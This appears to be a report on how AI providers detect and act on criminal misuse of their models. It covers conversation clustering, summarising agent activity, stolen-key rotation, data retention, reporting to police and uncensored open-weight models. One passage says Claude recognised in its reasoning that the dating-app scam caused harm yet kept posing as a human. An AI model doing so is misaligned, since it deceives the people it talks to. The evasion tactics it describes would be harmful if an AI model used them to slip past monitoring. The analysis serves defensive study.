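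These cases broke Anthropic's rules but were not necessarily crimes. A fraud gang that ran hundreds of accounts from one script would probably leave a similar trace, but the published tests do not show how often Clio would find it. In the main accuracy test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A model had written those conversations to fit a known set of topics, so the test did not cover criminals' attempts to avoid fitting one.

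Clio also helped find faults in other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared its ratings with the alerts from Anthropic's classifiers, cluster by cluster. The two agreed fairly well (r = 0.71). Where they differed, the researchers found that classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot expose mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

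Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that any behaviour is absent. They treat its clusters as leads, and Anthropic does not ban accounts because of a cluster alone. Another weakness for detecting crime is that Clio groups similar conversations, whereas the parts of one criminal project can be quite different. The question about payments, the invoice reminder and the web address would probably end up in three different clusters, each full of innocent conversations.

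### Summarising long activity

Hierarchical summarisation works better for a project with many different parts, if they all come from one account. A model summarises short stretches of activity, then summarises those summaries, and continues until the result is short enough for a reviewer or another model to read at once.

Suppose an AI agent takes 2,000 steps averaging 1,500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. One model can read the steps in batches of 20 and write a 200-token summary of each batch. The 100 summaries total 20,000 tokens, which a second model can easily read together and condense into a one-page account of the session. A third model can compare a month of these accounts. At each level, a model instructed to state what the customer is trying to achieve, against whom and with what evidence of permission will produce something more useful than one told only to be brief.

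Agents make such summaries more necessary. In its September 2026 case studies, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose lead agent divided work among many others running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so an agent could resume a campaign where it had stopped. A reviewer who opened one session would see only a fragment of the campaign. But when an agent reloads saved notes, they appear in its prompts, which may let the provider connect the sessions.

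Every level of summary can lose an important detail. If each of three levels has a 90% chance of keeping it, the detail has a 73% chance of reaching the top. A summary can also repeat the offender's story. When a customer tells an agent that the work is an authorised test, a careless summariser may report it as one, and the summaries above it will present this as fact. Summaries should therefore link to the original steps and distinguish what the customer claimed from what the records confirm.

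### Criminals who use a customer's key

Both methods help a provider understand what an account is doing, but the person using it may not be its owner. Several criminals in Anthropic's case studies used access keys they had stolen from the company's customers.

Some of them were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that developers had left in the code. During break-ins, the affiliates also took companies' AI keys and switched to using them for their own work. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue an attack on a nonprofit. Work also continued on a shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated that of the French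 national police.

A separate French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The attacker's software spread the requests over several keys, which mixed them with the legitimate owners' traffic. Anthropic says thieves took the keys in these cases from customers' systems and did not break into its own.

A stolen key has resale value and lets the thief run attacks at someone else's expense. It also hides the thief, because the provider's records link the activity to the key's owner. The payment details are genuine, the account has a long and innocent history, and any identity checks were done on the owner. If the provider bans the account, it cuts off the victim, and the thief moves to another key.

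To notice the theft, a provider has to look for a change within the account. Suppose a travel company's software sends 20,000 requests a day, and a thief adds 200. Total traffic rises by 1%, well within normal variation. But if the provider sorts the requests by subject, it finds 200 a day about breaking into networks, up from none. If the thief spreads those 200 requests across 50 stolen keys, each account gets only four more a day, and the provider then has to link requests from unrelated customers' accounts.

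Resellers make this even harder. Anthropic describes brokers who supply stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, which use up one key and replace it with another. One person's requests may then be spread across many accounts and mixed with those of other people, some of whom may only have wanted a discount. One reseller sold access to "Claude" but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group behind it sold to other resellers.

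An account is a poor unit for attribution. A provider can often say with confidence which key sent a set of requests, but it needs other evidence, such as network addresses, working hours, language and recurring targets, to identify who was behind them.

### Crimes divided between providers

Even a provider that connects all its own accounts may see only part of a crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some, such as a Chinese influence operator, use different models at different stages of their work. The hacktivist in Anthropic's study also checked findings from different models, and another criminal stole keys for several providers from one company that built products on their models.

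A scammer could research a victim with one company's model, write the messages with another's and translate them with a model on a laptop. Each company might correctly conclude that it had seen nothing criminal. OpenAI's case shows that people do split work across models this way, but nobody has published an estimate of how common it is. A single provider could not produce one from its own records.

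Companies do share some information. Anthropic published network addresses and Telegram group identifiers from several of its cases, which other companies can look for in their own logs. It says it also passed intelligence to authorities and unnamed industry partners where appropriate. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists two channels for working with other companies: the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, which works against child sexual abuse online. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) stresses the need for coordination and links to Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme through which companies exchange signs of abuse.

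Companies can share information about known abuse images more easily than about most criminal use of AI, because they can compare digital fingerprints of an image without exchanging the image itself. Fingerprinting does not work for scam messages when a model words each one differently. The companies would have to exchange descriptions of methods, which are vague, or details such as email and network addresses, which may belong to a victim of key theft.

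Privacy law restricts the second kind of exchange. In the European Union, such details usually count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, limits when a company may volunteer the contents of customers' messages. Usage data could also reveal a company's user base to its rivals, as Tamkin and colleagues note. Rivals that agree on which customers to refuse risk an antitrust complaint, so it is safer for each to share evidence but decide for itself. Separate decisions are also fairer to customers, because one company's false alert could otherwise shut an innocent person out of every major model.

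### Anthropic's 30-day rule

All these methods need records. Under zero data retention, a provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it then deletes the content, so it can't reinterpret that request in light of later ones. Clio's safety runs, for example, left out trusted organizations with such agreements, so they would also have missed a thief using a key stolen from one of those organizations.

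On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring organizations with zero data retention to let it store their conversations for 30 days if they wanted to use its strongest models. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) describes the safeguards. Anthropic's staff may read a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers use software that blocks copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The system automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days.

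Thirty days of records would cover all three weeks that the attacker used the stolen key and nearly all of the hacktivist's month, but only the last third of a 90-day project. A month is a compromise, and Anthropic has published no measurements of how much misuse it would miss with a week of records or how much more it would find with three months.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since it allows storage that has a legal basis and a limited purpose. But a law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents,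 and a bank may have to review and disclose every new company that holds its data.

### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with systems that run automated checks over stored conversations without giving their own staff access. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The table compares the two systems with the 30-day rule.

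| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Storage that Anthropic controls | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's with keys that the customer controls |
| What runs on it | Automated checks, then human review of flagged cases | Automated checks over a rolling window of traffic | Automated checks across related requests |
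| What signal leaves | Flagged conversations go to approved Anthropic reviewers | Alerts go to the customer | OpenAI gets the type and severity of the activity; the customer gets the full alert |
| Who can check an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which may choose to show OpenAI the evidence |

Both systems have since launched, at least in part. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, dates the start of OpenAI's rollout to September 22. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation described two versions, one with customer-controlled storage and one with encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic's system had entered public beta. Until it was ready, Anthropic had suspended its 30-day rule only for eligible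 customers, who could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

OpenAI retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, whatever the customer's agreement, because US law requires it to report such material. It can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the new system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which never had zero data retention.

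When OpenAI made its announcement, the two companies' positions seemed far apart. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect by sending the alerts to the customer. Its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving anything like the category and severity that OpenAI receives.

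### Who should receive the alert

Whether that is a good arrangement depends on who the criminal is. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank is the victim and is well placed to investigate, because it knows which of its employees and programs should be using the key. The provider can only guess. Anthropic says its checks look for stolen and leaked credentials, among other things. The bank is also well placed to investigate a dishonest employee, provided the alert reaches somebody else.

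If the customer is the criminal, an alert sent only to the customer is useless and may warn the offender. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which makes a front company less likely but not impossible. OpenAI's design is safer in this case because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong and can act on it. But it must rely on a label such as "cyber, severe", and can't read the conversation to check whether the classifier has mislabelled a lawful test. The burden of proof falls on the customer, who must disclose confidential material to appeal effectively.

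The thief who rotates among 50 keys is still hard to detect. If the keys belong to 50 companies that each hold their own records, each company receives at most a faint alert about its own four requests a day. OpenAI might notice that several customers had triggered the same category in the same week, but it could not tell from the category alone that one person was responsible. Both AI companies describe checks across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether those checks can compare the stored content of different customers, which this case requires.

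The customer's security staff now also have to investigate the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people who do this, but a smaller company may let the alerts pile up, and the provider might not know.

### The case for keeping records, and the case against

The best argument for retention is that some crimes can't be detected without it. Gogia points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Records also let a provider act on information that arrives late. If a victim reports a fraudulent website three weeks after it was created, the provider can search for the address and find the account whose user asked for help with it. It couldn't do this if it had kept only an alert labelled "fraud, moderate". Reviewers who can read the conversation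 can also clear innocent customers, which matters because most alerts are false.

The risks of storing conversations fall almost entirely on people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, the provider would store 9,999,000 harmless conversations to keep the 1,000 criminal ones. The harmless conversations may contain medical records, legal advice and unreleased products. Hackers can steal whatever a provider keeps, courts can demand it, and future managers can decide to use it for something else. Access logs and short deletion periods reduce these risks, but customers mostly have to trust the provider to follow its own rules.

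Customer-controlled storage seems to be the better compromise for large organizations with competent security teams. It preserves the records that a search or an appeal would need, and the most likely offender is an outsider or a single employee. The argument is weaker for small companies and anonymous accounts, where the person who holds the records may be the one who needs investigating. Short retention by the provider, with strict limits on who may read what, is easier to justify in those cases. Neither company has published a detection rate for its new system, so outsiders can't tell how much detection, if any, customers give up for privacy.

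### Encrypted assistants and sealed hardware

Some services aim to make conversations unreadable to the provider even while the model is answering. Ordinary end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, but with an AI assistant the recipient is the model, which has to process readable text on a server. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents are hidden even from people with full control of the server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as examples.

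Remote attestation lets users check what software the hardware is running. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it. The user's device compares this with the fingerprint of a version that outsiders have inspected, and sends the conversation only if the two match. This shows which detector is running, but not whether it is accurate.

A provider can place a text classifier or a probe inside the sealed environment, where it can block a reply or release a short signal. A probe works well here because a single score discloses very little of the text. Interpretability tools that produce long descriptions are less suitable because they would disclose what the user wants to keep private. To connect requests over time, the environment must also store an encrypted record between sessions, which some privacy systems are deliberately designed not to do.

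In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are awkward because any change to a classifier changes the fingerprint. A provider that wants to respond quickly to a new kind of fraud has to persuade users to trust new software each time, and users have to make sure the new version does not release more than the old one.

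A provider that cannot read the content of requests may still know which account sent each one, when, from what network address and how the customer paid. If an account suddenly starts sending requests all night from a new country, its key may have been stolen. Some designs would remove this information too. OpenPCC, a standard presented on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, hides prompts and replies from every participant and makes users anonymous, with protection against identification through payments or the timing of requests. A check inside the hardware might still block a criminal request, but the provider could not tell who had sent it or connect it with the next one. Investigators would have to start from evidence elsewhere, such as the messages in a victim's inbox, the path of the money or the files on a seized computer.

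## From an alert to a ban or a police report

When a detector raises an alert, someone at the provider has to decide whether it means anything and what to do. The options range from slowing the account down to telling the police, and the more drastic the step, the more a mistake hurts an innocent customer. The provider alone decides whether to ban an account, and far more cases end in a ban than reach the police.

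### A network of fake dating profiles

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides an investigation into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The scam case in the company's September 2026 collection illustrates them. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Users who wanted to keep chatting had to buy coins.

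Anthropic does not say what first raised suspicion. Its leads generally come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. A text classifier that checked one conversation at a time would probably have missed this fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few exchanges, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it still replied in character. The studio also reached Claude through resellers, whose accounts Anthropic often bans anyway, so the accounts may have attracted attention because of how they connected rather than the content of the conversations.

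The evidence that confirmed the fraud came largely from how the studio built its apps. Its documentation described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio varied the code from app to app to get past the stores' similarity checks. It instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, and its software generated fake likes and visitors. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. This tracking is stronger evidence of fraud than the personas' claims to be human, which could be part of a game, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it.

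Anthropic traced some of the accounts to the studio's own employees. It gave the app publishers' identities to Apple and Google but did not make them public. It then banned the accounts and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used to suggest replies and make pictures.

The ban cut off the studio's access to Claude but left the apps, the paid workers and the payment system in place, and it did not return anyone's money. The studio could also have connected the personas to another model. Anthropic has not reported whether the app stores removed the apps or whether anyone warned the users.

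Other cases in the collection show the same limit. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model, so the ban did not affect it. Another banned operator, who resold access to researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve, returned within days.

The "strengthen" stage uses a case to improve detection. Anthropic describes no new detector for the dating apps, but it does for an earlier case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity, along with a second detection method, and gave technical details to its partners.

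### How much proof each action needs

The proof required for an action, like a detector's threshold, should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The table uses US rules for the last two steps.

| Action | Who decides | What they need | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing an account or asking for identification | Provider | Suspicion | Delay, or the loss of some privacy |
| Banning an account | Provider | A conclusion that the customer broke its rules | Loss of access, at least until an appeal |
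| Telling police in an emergency | Provider | A good-faith belief that someone may die or be seriously hurt | A police visit or an arrest |
| Handing over conversations under a warrant | Judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Police read private conversations |
| Convicting someone | Judge or jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal record or prison |

The provider's own terms govern the first two steps. Anthropic reserves the right to slow or end a customer's access, according to an outside analysis by ConductAtlas. In June 2026, TechCrunch (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun asking for identification from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

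A company can ban an account without evidence of bad intent. Anthropic banned two accounts used for toxin research because their users were in a country it does not serve, and it did not claim that the researchers meant harm.

The emergency standard excludes most fraud, usually even a scam that empties thousands of bank accounts. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses customer data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury. It applies a similar test when it contacts the police on its own initiative.

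Police who investigate such a scam therefore need legal process. In the United States, they can obtain a customer's name, email address and payment details with a subpoena, but they generally need a search warrant for the conversations. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad, and tells the user about a request unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. It also encourages agencies to ask its business customers directly for their data where possible, but this helps little when the customer is the suspect.

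### Why a detector's score is weak evidence in court

A high score from a text classifier or a probe can justify a reviewer spending ten minutes reading a conversation. But a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person did and intended, and the score is not proof of either, because the same text gets the same score whoever wrote it.

If the court has the conversation, the detector's score adds almost nothing. The detector computed it from the same words the jury can read, so treating it as further evidence would count those words twice. If the provider has deleted the conversation, only the score remains, and the defence cannot show that the detector mistakenly flagged a joke.

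A score is worth more if someone else can check it, which requires the provider to keep several records.

| Record | What the defence could check |
|---|---|
| Complete log of prompts, replies, instructions and times | Whether the passage was fiction, a quotation or an answer to something the model wrote |
| Sign-in and network records | Whether the account's owner or a thief was using it |
| Versions of the detector and the model | Whether the same text still gets the same score |
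| Threshold in force that day | Whether the provider treated this customer like any other |
| Error rates on similar traffic | How often such alerts are wrong |
| Reviewer's notes | What the reviewer read and doubted, and who made the decision |

Suppose a probe gave a conversation a score of 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, and a defence expert who reruns it a year later gets 0.71. The provider may have retrained the probe in the meantime, or someone may have altered the log. Without a record of which version of the probe produced the first score, the expert can't tell which happened. The provider should also keep a working copy of the model, since nobody can rerun the probe without it.

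These records are useless to a defendant who never learns that an AI system started the case. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes traffic stops that US officers made because software had flagged a driver. The drivers learned the real reason only after they made inquiries or went to court. A Chicago police training slide on facial recognition advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

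### Two arrests that began with ChatGPT

A case in Florida shows how chatbot records can support a prosecution. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a girlfriend who had just left him. His messages turned into plans to rape and kill her, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, and OpenAI staff reviewed them and told the FBI. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds that the FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest.

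The deputies went to check that the woman was safe and found that she had kept screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages. They compared these with the ChatGPT log and arrested Zhou in May. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He pleaded guilty to all three on August 13. The judge gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction on his record.

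Zhou pleaded guilty, so the log was never tested at trial. It contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and some of what he wrote may have been untrue. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A chat log is good evidence that someone typed certain words, but investigators have to check separately whether the words are true.

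Missing replies are also an issue in Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's report reached Brazil through the FBI. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversations. The chatbot's replies could help either side, since they might show that it had proposed a story and he was playing along, or that it had urged him to get help and he had refused.

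### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then considered a ban and a police report. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's criteria for a report required at the time. The company has never published the conversations.

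Accounts differ on how strongly OpenAI's staff disagreed. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's page calling for OpenAI to disclose what it knew, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some of them wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. The government of British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit filed in September, alleging that the review team recommended a report and management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested either version. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that reporting people too readily could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

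The attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI found it only once her name became public. If a provider bans a person it considers dangerous without reporting them, it can lose track of them while nobody else starts looking.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today, and that the company had begun revising the criteria several months earlier, which would have been before the attack. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led OpenAI to report this one in time, provided it still had the conversations, but she doesn't mention such a review in her letter.

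In the letter, OpenAI also promised to better detect banned users who return and to regularly check the thresholds of its automated system. At the request of Canadian ministers, it agreed to set up direct contacts with the country's police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in San Francisco and says the company refused to give it the attacker's chat records. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and their families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge Canada's federal government to extend its planned online safety law to chatbots. Such a law could take some of these decisions away from the companies.

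### What the companies' figures show

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria led to more reports. OpenAI also did not say how many reports led to arrests. The table combines this figure with data from Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and both companies' reports on government requests. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States.

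| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | No total on its transparency page |
| Appeals against bans, January–June 2026 | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded | No total on its transparency page |
| Reports to NCMEC, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Reports to police about possible violence, July–September 2026 | No count on its transparency page | More than 200 |
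| Government requests for conversations, July–December 2025 | 2, both answered with data | 75, of which 62 produced data |
| Government requests for account details, July–December 2025 | 20, of which 7 produced data | 224, of which 146 produced data |
| Emergency requests, July–December 2025 | 0 | 10, of which 1 produced data |

About 11% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous six months, when the company reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2026). Either the company made more mistakes or it became more willing to correct them. The figures do not show how many bans were wrong, because spammers with many throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal and some innocent customers do not appeal either.

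Police seldom ask AI companies for users' conversations, though they are asking more often. OpenAI received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the previous six months. It also received 620 requests for account details and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small partly because detectives have no reason to contact an AI company unless they know that a suspect used its model.

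US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI sent NCMEC about 63,000 reports of it per quarter, some 300 times its number of reports about violence. Most of this gap may come from how common the material is and how easily software can match known images. The legal duty also leaves a company less room to decide that a borderline case doesn't warrant a report.

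### Whether companies should report more

A provider may be the only one besides the user who knows about a planned crime. Zhou told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend was unaware of the threats he was typing, so she could not have reported them. In Tumbler Ridge, a report might have led the police to visit the attacker months before the shooting. Nobody can know whether a visit would have prevented the shooting, although the province argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have.

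However, we are singling out one account with hindsight. To judge a broader reporting rule, the public would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. Because serious violence is rare, most of the extra reports would probably concern people who were never going to attack anyone. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing either number.

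Police can also treat a lead from a machine as if it were a conclusion. Laperruque cites at least three cases reported over the past year in which someone spent months in jail because of a false facial recognition match. He also describes an immigration officer who testified about a raid based on a software tool's lead but did not know what data the tool had used. A report from an AI company should be safer because a person has read the conversation first, but less so when reviewers are overworked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

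Surveillance also affects people whom nobody reports. 虎嗅网 warns that users who fear being watched, including those who most need help, may stop discussing violent thoughts. It compares the problem to the one therapists face under *Tarasoff*, a California court ruling that required them to protect people threatened by their patients. But a therapist usually knows the patient and answers to a professional body. A reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text, and no outside body oversees the company's criteria.

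The case for reporting more readily seems stronger for threats to life. OpenAI's 200 reports in a quarter amount to about two a day. If half were mistaken, about 100 people would have faced needless police attention. That would be a serious harm, but perhaps an acceptable one if the other reports prevented even a few killings. How much harm a mistaken report does depends largely on what the police do first. In Florida, they checked on the woman and looked for other evidence before they arrested anyone. Providers could help by sending both sides of the conversation and stating what they have not verified.

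Fraud seldom justifies the same haste. A provider can preserve the records, warn the companies that could stop the payments, and leave the police to get a warrant. In the dating-app case, Apple and Google could remove the apps, which would probably protect users sooner than a criminal investigation of a studio in China.

More reporting could also drive offenders to models that no company monitors. Suppose a provider now reports 60% of its dangerous customers, and a broader policy would raise this to 80% of those who stay. If a share *q* of the dangerous customers leave because of the policy, the provider will report 80% × (1 − *q*) of the original group, which is more than 60% only if *q* is below 25%. Nobody has published an estimate of *q*, and it probably differs between crimes. Zhou kept typing his plans into ChatGPT for about two months, apparently without worrying about who might read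 them. A fraud gang that already rotates accounts and uses several companies' models could leave much more easily.

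## Crimes committed with models that no company monitors

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no provider can log the prompts, screen them or ban the user. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also can't improve the safeguards on copies people already have or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

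### A ban that left the system running

The clearest published example is the surveillance system that a consultant designed with Claude for Mali's intelligence service, although the system is a state project rather than an ordinary crime. According to Anthropic, the platform, called Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who switches SIM cards. It also writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

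Anthropic's ban ended the use of Claude in the design work, but the finished platform runs on local models at the service's premises, so Anthropic cannot see whose numbers the officers look up or stop them from doing so. Anthropic could observe the project only while the consultant was using Claude to build it.

Other offenders may switch to open models after a ban. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that some had switched when the company's safeguards or enforcement became too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Nobody has published a count of those who switched.

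### How common unguarded models are

Many people publish copies of open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such "uncensored" models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

The uncensored models had an average of 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of all downloads. A typical model therefore probably had far fewer than the average. The total is also not a count of users, because one program may download the same model many times.

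The applications people build with these models are better evidence of misuse. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) identified 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 25%, or about 410, as explicitly malicious. That figure does not show how many were used in crimes.

A criminal can also use a model running on somebody else's computer. Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and some owners accidentally leave it open to the internet. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and Censys (2026) found about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries over roughly ten months. Many appeared only briefly, but about 23,000 appeared persistently. Someone who uses such a machine needs no account, and any records belong to the owner, who may not know the machine is exposed.

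### How far open models trail in hacking

Criminals who leave the commercial providers usually have to accept a weaker model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that among closed models, GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, and the two leaders in October each scored 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

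AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI counted the time between the releases of comparable models, while Epoch AI counted back from October, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, only about four months after GPT-5.5.

Open models have also become better at carrying out long attacks. In one of AISI's tests, a model must complete 32 steps to break fully into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, typically stalled around step 11. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released a month later, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. A real company should be harder to break into, because the simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders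 responding to the attack, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a real crime. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once.

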